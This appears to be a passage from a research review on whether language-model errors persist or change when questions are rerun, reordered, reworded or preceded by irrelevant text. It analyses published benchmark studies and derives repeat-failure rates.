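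Retrieval reduced errors overall. It also made many persistent errors unstable and a smaller number of unstable errors persistent. Paraphrases of the same question can retrieve different documents.

One passage was about a bar owner who retired in 1989. Without retrieval, the model mostly chose a continuation that gave the year as 1992, with a self-consistency of 0.82. With retrieval, some paraphrases led the search to a document with the right year, and the model switched to 1989. Other paraphrases didn't, and the model kept its old answer, so self-consistency fell to 0.45.

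This is an improvement for the user, since the model now sometimes correctly answers a question it nearly always got wrong. In another case retrieval did harm. Without it, the model mostly chose the correct continuation of a passage about a boxing trainer. But the passage contained little that the search could use, and unrelated documents sometimes led the model to a wrong answer.

The evidence for this explanation is much stronger on Wiki-FACTOR than on FEVER. On Wiki-FACTOR, the search returned different documents for different paraphrases on 69% to 75% of the unstable questions, compared with 42% to 46% of the persistent errors and 24% to 29% of the consistently correct answers. On FEVER, the documents changed for at least 80% of the questions in every group, and for a few models they changed slightly less often on the unstable questions than on the others. Ganesh and colleagues also did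 not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so some of the searches may have been for something slightly different.

### Why the order of options matters

The simplest way for order to change an answer is for the model to prefer a position or a letter. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) reports an example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with "heat" as option A, the model chose A. When the options were rotated so that "heat" became B, C and then D, the model still chose A, which now stood for electrical, solar or light energy. It was right in one order out of four, so p = 0.25.

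In the three orders where the model was wrong, it still gave the correct answer, "heat", between 32% and 44% of the probability, but it gave the option in position A more.

Position preference is only part of the explanation. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, all but a few of which a model could rule out when it judged them separately. Shuffling all 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.0% of those from Google's Gemma 4 12B. Shuffling only the ruled-out options still changed 15.3% and 6.0%. Position preference can't explain these changes, because the remaining options kept their positions and letters.

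### Thousands of layouts for each question

Twenty orders are too few to tell a question that the model always fails from one that it fails 95% of the time. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, went much further. They took 100 questions from each of 78 multiple-choice test sets and combined several changes:

- the labels of the options (letters, numbers, Roman numerals, Greek letters or keyboard symbols)
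- the separators between the options
- the order of the options
- the wording of the instructions
- the presence or absence of worked examples

This produced more than 6,500 layouts per question and about 250 million answers from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

For each question, Habba and colleagues calculated a success rate, the share of layouts in which the model was right. This rate estimates p over changes of layout. The model got some questions wrong in every layout and others right in every one. The paper charts the distribution of these rates but doesn't state what share of the questions lies at either end. Habba and colleagues propose defining an inherently hard question as one the model gets wrong in every layout.

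That definition is strict, and each added layout makes it stricter. A question with p = 0.001 is a persistent failure for any practical purpose, but the model would be expected to get it right six or seven times over 6,500 layouts. On the other hand, failure in every layout is unusually good evidence of a lasting problem. Some layouts always put the correct option first and others always put it last, so a preference for one end of the list can't be the cause.

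Those same layouts probably explain the paper's most dramatic result, in which a model called OLMo scored from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, depending on the prompt. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% when the correct answer came first and 0% when it came last. Habba and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the range of scores, though in the cases they show it usually remained wider than 20 points.

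### Is the scoring to blame?

Some of the apparent instability comes from how researchers mark the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of marking seven models' answers across 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions and the format of the answers. The rule-based method took the option with the highest probability or looked for an exact match. The other method used a second language model to judge whether the written answer meant the same as the correct one. For Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with rule-based marking and 0.5 points when a language model marked the answers.

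Ganesh and colleagues scored options by probability, so this criticism may apply to their results. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier comparison which found that, when written answers and first-token probabilities disagreed, the written answers were more robust to reordering.

Hua and colleagues conclude that marking methods, rather than the models, may be responsible for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. Their scores support this better than their question-level data do. They had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates. Correctness changed at least once across the templates for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA Diamond.

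They also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement across all 12 templates that corrects for chance in much the same way as error consistency. It converts directly:

repeat-failure rate = e + κ(1 − e)

Kappa ranged from 0.67 on GPQA Diamond to 0.79 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The repeat-failure rate can't be lower than kappa, so on every benchmark at least two-thirds of the failures recurred under another template. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, kappa was 0.77 and the error rate on the whole benchmark was about 10%, so the repeat-failure rate was about 79%, far above chance.

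*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion than Hua and colleagues, but the two papers differ more in what they call the effect than in how large they find it. The *Brittlebench* brittleness score is the share of variation in correctness that comes from answers to the same question changing between right and wrong, rather than from some questions being harder than others. It is nearly the same as 1 − κ. The score was about half for most open models and somewhat more than a quarter for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Hua and colleagues' kappas correspond to scores of 21% to 33%.

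The repeat-failure rate is roughly 1 − (brittleness × accuracy). A model with a brittleness of 25% and an accuracy of 80% would repeat about 80% of its failures. One with a brittleness of 50% and an accuracy of 65% would repeat about 68%, compared with 35% by chance alone. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so their scores include answer changes that a plain rerun would have produced. They also changed more than the prompts' layout, adding typing errors and rewording questions.

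A test of layout alone padded the prompt by adding spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around it. The most harmful padding lowered accuracy by an average of 21.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but by only 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for GPT-5.

### Newer models

The newest models in Ganesh and colleagues' study date from 2024. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, tested much more recent ones on 1,700 difficult questions, most at graduate level and the rest from law exams. Six of the models write text in the usual way. Others, such as TypeSafe's Jev, assign a probability to each option directly, without producing text. The researchers moved each option together with its label, so only the order changed.

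The ambiguity measure combines several kinds of change, which Song and colleagues counted separately. The table compares each question in its original order with the same question in reverse order.

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol (OpenAI) | 56 | 62 | 52 | +6 |
| Jev 1.14 | 113 | 120 | 176 | +7 |
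| AutoTrust-JEV-9B (an open imitation of Jev) | 167 | 170 | 377 | +3 |

Of all the changed answers, 31% for GPT-6.1-sol, 43% for Jev and 53% for the imitation went from one wrong answer to another. Those inputs were failures both before and after the change, so counting every changed answer would have overstated how much the sets of failed inputs changed, by a large and unpredictable amount.

Jev failed on 840 questions in the original order and answered 120 of them correctly in the reverse order, so its repeat-failure rate was 86%, compared with the 49% expected by chance. GPT-6.1-sol repeated between 87% and 92% of its failures if its accuracy was within the range for the six text-writing models, about 56% to 72%. GLM-5.3-Flash, a recent Chinese model, was less steady, changing 620 of its 1,700 answers while its score rose by only 26 questions.

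Some of these changes could be ordinary variation between runs, so Song and colleagues also sent each question eight times in its original order. Reordering clearly had an effect of its own on the twelve imitations of Jev. They gave the same answer in all eight repeats for 91.9% to 100% of the questions. When the order varied, they gave at least one wrong answer on 23.2% to 64.2% of the questions they had first answered correctly.

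*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found no such gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answered multiple-choice questions about 240 clips. Changing the prompt, including reassigning the answer letters, left 82.5% to 91.7% of the answers the same. Repeating the original prompt left 88.9% and 90.0% the same, so most of the apparent effect of the prompt was indistinguishable from the variation between identical runs.

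High accuracy can also hide instability. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test and found no meaningful effect on performance. But GPT-5 answered 98.8% of them correctly before the shuffle, which leaves about 12 failures. If it had failed on 12 different questions afterwards, its score would have been the same and only 24 outcomes, or 2.3%, would have changed. In an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models, cited in *Bits or permutations?*, position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few errors to reveal it.

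## Rewording the question

Users ask for the same thing in different words. Rewording is harder to test than changing the layout, which leaves the question the same, because a paraphrase may ask for something slightly different. In that case, a different answer is not a sign of instability.

*Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models: four from OpenAI, six sizes of Qwen 3, and three other open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematical ones, GSM8K and MATH-500. The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list, and they ran at temperature zero.

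### Making and checking the paraphrases

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint, either about structure (reorder the clauses, say) or about tone (formal, casual, polite and so on). Every paraphrase then had to pass three filters:

- **Word overlap.** It had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, relative to the shorter of the two texts.
- **A model's judgement.** GPT-4.1-mini had to agree that the two questions were interchangeable.
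- **Entailment.** A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, had to find that each question implied the other, with a score of at least 0.75.

After filtering, GSM8K had an average of 8.4 paraphrases per problem. Five people then judged whether the two questions in each of about 1,250 pairs "ask the exact same thing". They agreed with the filters on 98.0% of the pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA, 94.6% from MATH-500 and 92.4% from GSM8K.

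### Accuracy on any, on average and on all wordings

The researchers calculated three accuracies over the wordings of each question: the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording, the average over all wordings, and the share it gets right in every wording. They also used two measures of change. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the label of the original answer (such as "correct") differs from the most common label across the paraphrases. The non-determinism rate is the share of questions whose answers receive at least two different labels.

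The results for GPT-4.1 were:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Any wording | Average | All wordings | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 85.7% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 9.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 96.5% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 3.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.9% |

Across all 13 models, average accuracy on the reworded questions was mostly within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. When the models answered without first reasoning at length, the mismatch rate reached 23.3% and the non-determinism rate reached 47.6%.

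The researchers treat any-wording accuracy as a measure of what a model knows but can't reliably retrieve. They argue that a right answer to an open question is unlikely to be luck, since a model asked for the capital of France could name thousands of cities. This argument is less convincing when a model is choosing between two plausible dates, because it will sometimes be right without knowing the answer. Any-wording accuracy also rises as more wordings are tried, while all-wordings accuracy falls.

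The all-wordings figures for mathematics need some caution, because a second set of results in the appendix gives GPT-4.1 87.2% on GSM8K instead of 70.0%. Only the lower figure fits the model's average accuracy of 89.7%. GPT-4.1 got 93.6% of the problems right by majority vote across the wordings. If it got 87.2% right in every wording, it got another 6.4% right in at least half of them, and its average accuracy would be at least 90.4%. But the lower figure means that 26.5% of the problems drew both right and wrong answers, while the paper gives a non-determinism rate of 15.1%. The mismatch rates are consistent throughout the paper.

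### Wrong answers and abstentions

On the two factual benchmarks, the labels were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted" (for answers such as "I don't know"), so a mismatch can be between an incorrect answer and a question not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B answered only 1.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, yet its mismatch rate was 21.8%.

The appendix gives separate rates for questions that the model first got right and first got wrong, so the counts can be recovered. Of 1,026 questions, about 224 changed label, but only 11 of these involved a correct answer (8 lost and 3 gained). The other 213 moved between a wrong answer and no answer. These changes matter because only a wrong answer can mislead users, but they don't affect which questions the model answers correctly.

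On TruthfulQA, the same model scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote. Its mismatch rate was 23.1% (89 of 385 questions). The model lost a correct answer on 22 of these questions and gained one on another 22, so its score stayed the same even though correctness changed on 11.4% of all questions. The other 45 mismatches were again changes between wrong answers and abstentions.

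The mismatch rates for mathematics use only two labels, correct and incorrect, so every mismatch is a flip. The highest mismatch rate without long reasoning, 23.3%, is for mathematics, but it comes from the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on 129 MATH-500 problems.

### How many failures survive rewording

The appendix also reports how many of the questions that a model failed in their original wording it got right by majority vote. The rest are repeat failures. For GSM8K, this gives:

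| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Mismatch rate | Repeat-failure rate, original to majority | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 62.7% | 17.7% | 79% | 40% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.1% | 11.4% | 71% | 19% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 90.8% | 5.7% | 70% | 9% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 93.2% | 4.8% | 77% | 8% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.6% | 3.3% | 83% | 7% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 94.2% | 4.1% | 80% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 3.1% | 78% | 6% |

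The researchers conclude that larger models are more consistent, and the mismatch rates support this. But the improvement is in correct answers, where the majority vote overturned 16.0% of the smallest Qwen model's and only 3.2% of the largest one's. Failures were about as likely to repeat in both models, and relative to chance, the largest model's failures were far more persistent than the smallest one's. The rates for the four most accurate models are imprecise because each is based on only 53 to 65 failures.

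GPT-4.1's failures repeated more often on the factual benchmarks. When abstentions are counted as failures, 87% repeated on TruthfulQA and 93% on SimpleQA, compared with the 25% and 62% expected by chance.

These rates describe a vote over many wordings, but a user who gets a bad answer will probably try just one more. The appendix gives the chance that two wordings of the same problem get different labels, which is 0.08 for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. That figure includes pairs that match a wording with itself. If D is the chance after removing those pairs and e is the average error rate of 10.3%, the formula 1 − D/(2e) gives a repeat-failure rate of roughly 57% from one wording to another.

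This is much lower than 78%, partly because many of the failures came from wordings of problems that the model usually solved. GPT-4.1 failed 6.4% of the problems by majority vote, so those problems can account for at most 6.4 of the 10.3 points of average error. The other failures make up more than a third of the total.

Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering raised their accuracy on GSM8K and lowered the mismatch rate at every size. It also cut the 0.6B model's repeat-failure rate from 79% to 62%, while the 32B model's rose from 80% to 84%, a difference of a few problems. On SimpleQA, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for four of the six sizes. For the 0.6B model, it rose from 9.1% to 28.4%, mainly because the model stopped abstaining on most questions and gave wrong answers instead.

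### Six wordings of 53,000 questions

In a much larger study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) took 52,935 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave all six versions to 34 models. The answer options and their order stayed the same. On average, the models gave the same answer to every version of around 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. Most models lost accuracy on the paraphrases, but their ranking hardly changed.

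The averages make typical models look more consistent than they are. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones were more consistent, which Lunardi and colleagues found hard to explain fully. A possible reason is that the six weakest models each chose the same option number every time. That would explain why their scores are almost identical on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%, even though they come from five different developers. If these six never changed an answer, the other 28 gave a consistent answer to about 64% to 82% of the questions.

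The models were least consistent on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school English exams. Suppose 30% of the answers changed at some point across the six wordings. At most 60% of the pairs of wordings can disagree on any one question, so the disagreement rate is at most 18%, by the calculation used for reordered options. With an average error rate of 47%, at least 81% of failures across the 34 models would repeat in another wording, compared with about 54% by chance.

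Lunardi and colleagues had not yet checked the paraphrases by hand. The number of different answers rises as they add paraphrases, which they take as a sign of quality. But adding a paraphrase can't lower this number, so bad paraphrases would raise it too.

Some benchmarks deliberately collect unstable questions, so their results are little help in estimating how common instability is. Choi (2025) built *RoParQ* from 31,610 multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings with eight orders of the options. Choi kept a question only if Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got one or two of the three wordings right in all eight orders. About a third of the questions met this condition.

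Even that third overstates the effect of wording. Suppose wording had no effect and a model had an independent 95% chance of being right in each order. It would get all eight orders right, and the question would meet Choi's condition, 66% of the time.

### When the paraphrase changes the question

Some of the instability in these studies may come from faulty paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, the human checkers disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. If 7.6% of the paraphrases were faulty and the faults were spread evenly, almost half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase. One faulty paraphrase can lower all-wordings accuracy and raise the non-determinism rate, but it rarely changes the majority answer, so it affects the mismatch rate less.

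The researchers tested this by also requiring GPT-5 to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, which raised agreement with the human checkers to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.66% to 1.35%. The weaker models' rates changed little, with Llama-3 8B going from 13.7% to 13.1% and Qwen-3 0.6B from 17.7% to 18.8%. The researchers say their conclusions hold under the stricter filter, which is true for the weaker models, but a third to a half of the apparent instability in the two strong models disappeared.

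The MATH-500 results also hint that some paraphrases may be faulty. With reasoning on, the four largest Qwen-3 models solved all or all but one of the problems in the original wording, and after rewording each lost exactly three by majority vote. If they all lost the same three, faulty paraphrases are a more likely cause than a shared weakness.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words in MMLU questions with synonyms and, separately, rearrange the grammar without changing the words. Synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.7 points, and rearrangement lowered it by 1.6. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on particular words than on sentence structure.

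But they also replaced words in the answer options. In their example, the question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the established name of Maslow's theory, so the new question no longer tests quite the same knowledge. Most of the stronger models lost between 8 and 10 points regardless of their accuracy, as would happen if the synonyms had spoiled a fixed share of the questions.

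Romanou and colleagues got a very different result when they reworded only the question. They used three kinds of paraphrase, one of which changed the vocabulary. A language model and human annotators checked samples of all their changes to the prompts and found that 99.8% kept the information needed to answer. The most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 points over six benchmarks, and no open model lost more than 1.2 points. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 points.

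These are changes in accuracy, so they could hide many answers that went from right to wrong if a similar number went from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues also point out that a language model's paraphrase may be easier to answer than the original because its wording is more standard.

### When the marking changes the result

The other objection is that the way researchers mark answers can make models look more sensitive to rewording than they are. Hua and colleagues traced much of the apparent sensitivity to rigid marking rules, which reject right answers in an unexpected form. They reworded the instructions around a question, not the question itself, but the same fault could affect any paraphrase study. Not all automatic rules have this fault. On MATH, where their rules recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, accuracy varied as little as when a language model did the marking.

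*Same Question, Different Answers* largely meets this objection. It treats equivalent mathematical answers, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same. For the factual questions, four language models judged each answer, and a label counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both OpenAI judges. This strict rule may be why the TruthfulQA results cover 405 of the 511 questions for GPT-4.1 and only 235 for Qwen-3 0.6B with reasoning. If so, the missing questions are probably borderline cases that flip easily, which would make the published rates too low.

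Differences in marking may explain why another study found far more instability. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made tiny changes to 677 GSM8K problems, such as replacing the characters' names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted how often a model solved the original but failed the new version. The rate was 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

*Same Question, Different Answers* made larger changes to problems from the same benchmark, yet two wordings gave different outcomes only about 19% of the time for Llama-3 8B and 12% for Qwen-2.5 7B, counting changes in both directions. Han and colleagues told the models to put the final answer after a special marker. If changing how the numbers were written also changed how the models wrote their answers, some of the flips may be grading errors.

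In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), the choice among four versions of the instructions accounted for 2.7% of the uncertainty in an average MMLU score. Messing excluded a fifth version, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of its responses broke off before giving one, and marking them as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the uncertainty to 70%.

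### Subtracting the noise of a rerun

Even with perfect paraphrases and marking, some outcomes would differ just because the model answered twice. *Same Question, Different Answers* relies on temperature zero to prevent this. The remaining noise is probably small for the open models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, but OpenAI's models can be less consistent. In the experiment on AI judges described earlier, GPT-4.1-mini changed 7.9% of its verdicts at temperature zero. That was a different task, but the model's mismatch rate on GSM8K was only 2.7%, so we can't tell how much of that rate comes from the paraphrases without a rerun of the original wording.

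Messing repeated each combination of question, instructions and temperature eight times and estimated the two sources of variation separately, so the 2.7% excludes rerun noise. However, it describes the average score, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out, so results on many individual questions could still have changed. Messing also varied only the instructions, not the questions.

Two other studies separate the effect of rewording from the effect of rerunning, but neither measures correctness. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to pick the 20 most important genes from a table of experimental results. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they were rerun on the same prompt, but very different lists for two similar prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may have been right to respond differently.

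*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that the prompt explained 36% of the variation in how original the models' ideas were, while reruns explained 11%. For the number of ideas, reruns explained more of the variation (34%) than the prompt did (4%).

The comparison that comes closest is the one described at the start, from the later paper by Faghih and colleagues, in which Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 17.2% of the time between wordings and 6.6% of the time within one. Subtracting one from the other has an exact meaning. If the model's success probability is p1 in one wording and p2 in another, the chance that answers to the two wordings disagree is

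p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)

and the average chance that two answers to the same wording disagree is

p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)

The difference between these is (p1 − p2)², the squared change in success probability that the new wording causes. For Qwen-3 8B, its average is 17.2% − 6.6%, or 10.6%. Rewording would produce this average if it turned certain failure into certain success, or the reverse, on about one question in ten, or if it moved every question's success probability by about 33 percentage points. In the first case, a user who rewords a failed question would usually fail again but would occasionally find a wording that always works. In the second, rewording would often help a little, but the user might still need several attempts.

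## Adding irrelevant text before the question

Language models often receive a question along with other text, such as earlier messages, search results, long files or the output of software tools, and much of it is irrelevant. Testing the effect of irrelevant text avoids the main problem with paraphrases, because the question's wording stays the same.

The added text has to be irrelevant. An older test added supposedly irrelevant remarks to school mathematics problems, but some of them were relevant. *Revisiting GSM Symbolic* repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, and compared the results before and after removing those remarks. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using meaningless text.

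### Ten blocks of made-up words

They built a vocabulary of 10,000 random strings of three to eight letters, leaving out recognisable English words, and joined them into ten blocks of 10,000 tokens each. One block begins "nwz grfogdm qzdk cfkywa". They put a block before the question as a separate message.

The questions came from four benchmarks, with 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult questions from many fields), and 190 from GPQA Diamond. Each of eight models answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten blocks, all at temperature 1. Six models answered without reasoning first, and the other two used their lowest reasoning setting.

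For each question, let p0 be the model's success probability without added text and p1 its average success probability over the ten blocks. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

- **Instability** is the mean of |p1 − p0| over all questions.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the mean of p0 − p1 over the 10% of questions with the largest drops.

Suppose the added text makes the model go from always right to always wrong on 10% of questions, and from always wrong to always right on another 10%. Accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 20% and worst-tail degradation is 100%.

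### Subtracting what chance would produce

Both measures have a noise floor. Worst-tail degradation has the higher one, because choosing the questions with the largest drops partly means choosing those with the worst luck. Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor with a bootstrap, a method that creates imaginary experiments by resampling real results:

1. Take a question's 20 results without added text, say 15 right and 5 wrong.
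2. Draw 20 results from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw. These are the imaginary baseline.
3. Draw ten more pairs from the same 20 results. These are the imaginary answers with the ten blocks.
4. Do this for every question and calculate both measures. Chance alone produced any difference, since both sets of draws came from the same results.
5. Repeat the procedure 1,000 times, average the two measures, and subtract the averages from the measured values.

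The correction is large. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, worst-tail degradation was 20.6% before correction and the floor was 10.6%, so about half of the apparent damage was noise. Uncorrected figures can also make different models look alike. On GPQA Diamond, instability before correction was 8.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 9.2% for GPT-4.1. After correction, the figures were 3.0% and 5.6%, because DeepSeek's answers varied more without any added text, which made its floor higher.

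Subtracting the floor probably removes too much, because noise doesn't inflate every drop. If a question's success probability falls by 60 points, noise might make the measured drop 55 points one time and 65 the next, but the average would still be about 60.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also estimated worst-tail degradation by splitting the answers in two. They used one half to choose the worst 10% of questions and the other half to measure the drop on those questions. This estimate was higher than the bootstrap estimate for 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, it was 12.0%, compared with 10.0% from the bootstrap.

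### Steady scores and large drops

The table gives the corrected results for three of the eight models.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy (points) | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | SimpleQA | 50.0% | −0.9 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
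| GPT-5.4 | MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPQA Diamond | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | SimpleQA | 31.0% | +0.4 | 2.3% | 7.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | MMLU-Pro | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3% | 47.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | GPQA Diamond | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | SimpleQA | 28.7% | −1.8 | 9.6% | 51.6% |

Mistral-Large-3 lost only 1.8 points on SimpleQA, but its success probability fell by about half on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models that didn't reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were mostly lower, partly because a model that gets 5% of the questions right has few right answers to lose.

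Irrelevant text can raise a model's score. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond when 10,000 tokens of nonsense preceded the question. Its instability in that test, 13.6%, was the highest in the study.

Zhang and colleagues report that the most improved 10% and the most degraded 10% of questions account for 88.3% of the change on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce much the same concentration, so this doesn't show that the added text singled out a few fragile questions. GPT-5.5's noise floors imply that the worst tenth would account for 1.06 of the 2.2 points of chance instability. Chance gains and losses are equally likely, so the best tenth would account for as much, bringing the total to about 96%. Chance changes are this concentrated because most questions have p close to 0 or 1 and hardly vary.

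### How many failures come back

These results set a lower limit on the repeat-failure rate, which can be derived in two steps. The first step considers a plain rerun, without added text. Two runs disagree 50% of the time on a question with p = 0.5, which is four times the 12.5 points that the question adds to its model's noise floor for instability. The ratio is smaller for any other question, so the disagreement rate between plain reruns is at most about four times the floor, or roughly 9% for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro. Since the model's error rate is 19.8%, at least 77% of its failures would repeat in a plain rerun.

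The second step accounts for the effect of the added text. GPT-5.5's instability before correction was 4.6%, with a net gain of 0.3 points, so the gains were 2.45 points and the losses 2.15. Even if all the gains were on questions that the model had always failed, they would remove only 2.45 of the 19.8 points of error, or 12%. The repeat-failure rate is therefore at least 77% − 12%, or about 64% when calculated from unrounded figures.

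| Model, on MMLU-Pro | Repeat-failure rate on a plain rerun, at least | From no added text to added text, at least | Rate expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 64% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 64% | 21% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85% | 72% | 29% |

The true rates are probably much higher, since both steps assume the worst case and the second uses instability that is partly noise. For Mistral-Large-3, losses make up about 70% of the change. The irrelevant text mainly adds new failures and leaves most of the old ones in place.

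### How nonsense can change an answer

One of the questions was "Compute 22 / 2 + 9". Without added text, GPT-5.4 first answered "A. 19", then worked out that the result was 20 and changed its answer to H. With the made-up words in front, it started with the same wrong option but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Another question asked which of ten letters is a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, when it saw only the question, and correctly chose E when the made-up words came first.

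Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify errors on questions where GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation mistakes, as were 37% of those that disappeared. On SimpleQA, nearly all the errors were false facts.

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for a cause inside five older open models. In their example, putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's score for "Berlin" as the next word by 1.1. These scores are logarithmic, so the drop cuts the odds of "Berlin" against a rival word to a third of what they were, provided the rival's score stays the same. A drop of this size matters only if the two words' scores were fairly close to begin with.

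Much of the effect involved attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier words to the word it is about to produce. With the irrelevant sentence present, some heads shifted part of their attention from the question to that sentence, and passed on more information about computers and less that supported the right answer. When Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text, the models recovered 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four tasks.

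This explanation may not apply to the made-up words. In one of Kukreja and colleagues' examples, adding a single unrelated word, "Calculator.", lowered the score by only 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also point out that their nonsense text shares almost no words with the questions or answers, so copying words from the added text can't be the whole cause.

### Differences between one irrelevant text and another

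Instability compares answers without added text to an average over ten blocks, so it misses differences between the blocks. For example, a model might answer a question correctly half the time without added text (p0 = 0.5), but always get it right after five of the blocks and always get it wrong after the other five. Then p1 is also 0.5 and the question adds nothing to instability, even though the block determines whether the answer is right. Two answers per block are too few to detect such differences on individual questions.

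*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found such differences after a much smaller change, a different date in the system prompt. Many AI services insert the current date into this prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. The study gave nine open models the same questions with every date of 2024 in turn, after checking that none of the answers depended on the date. On multiple-choice questions, it took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling didn't affect those answers.

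The gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points over three benchmarks. It was largest for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, at 6.1 points, a net difference of 12 questions out of 198. These are the gaps between the highest and lowest scores across 366 dates, so scores on two dates picked at random would usually differ by less. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing the date affected the score about as much as reordering the answer options did.

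No particular date was better across models. A given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, as expected by chance. Without a date in the prompt, each model's score fell within its range across the year's dates. Comparing the prompt without a date to the average over all dates would therefore have shown little or no effect, even though changing the date changed answers.

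### Which questions change

Zhang and colleagues found no sign that some questions are fragile for every model, which would have let users learn to handle those questions with care. For each pair of models, they correlated the changes in success probability across questions. The average correlation was 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA.

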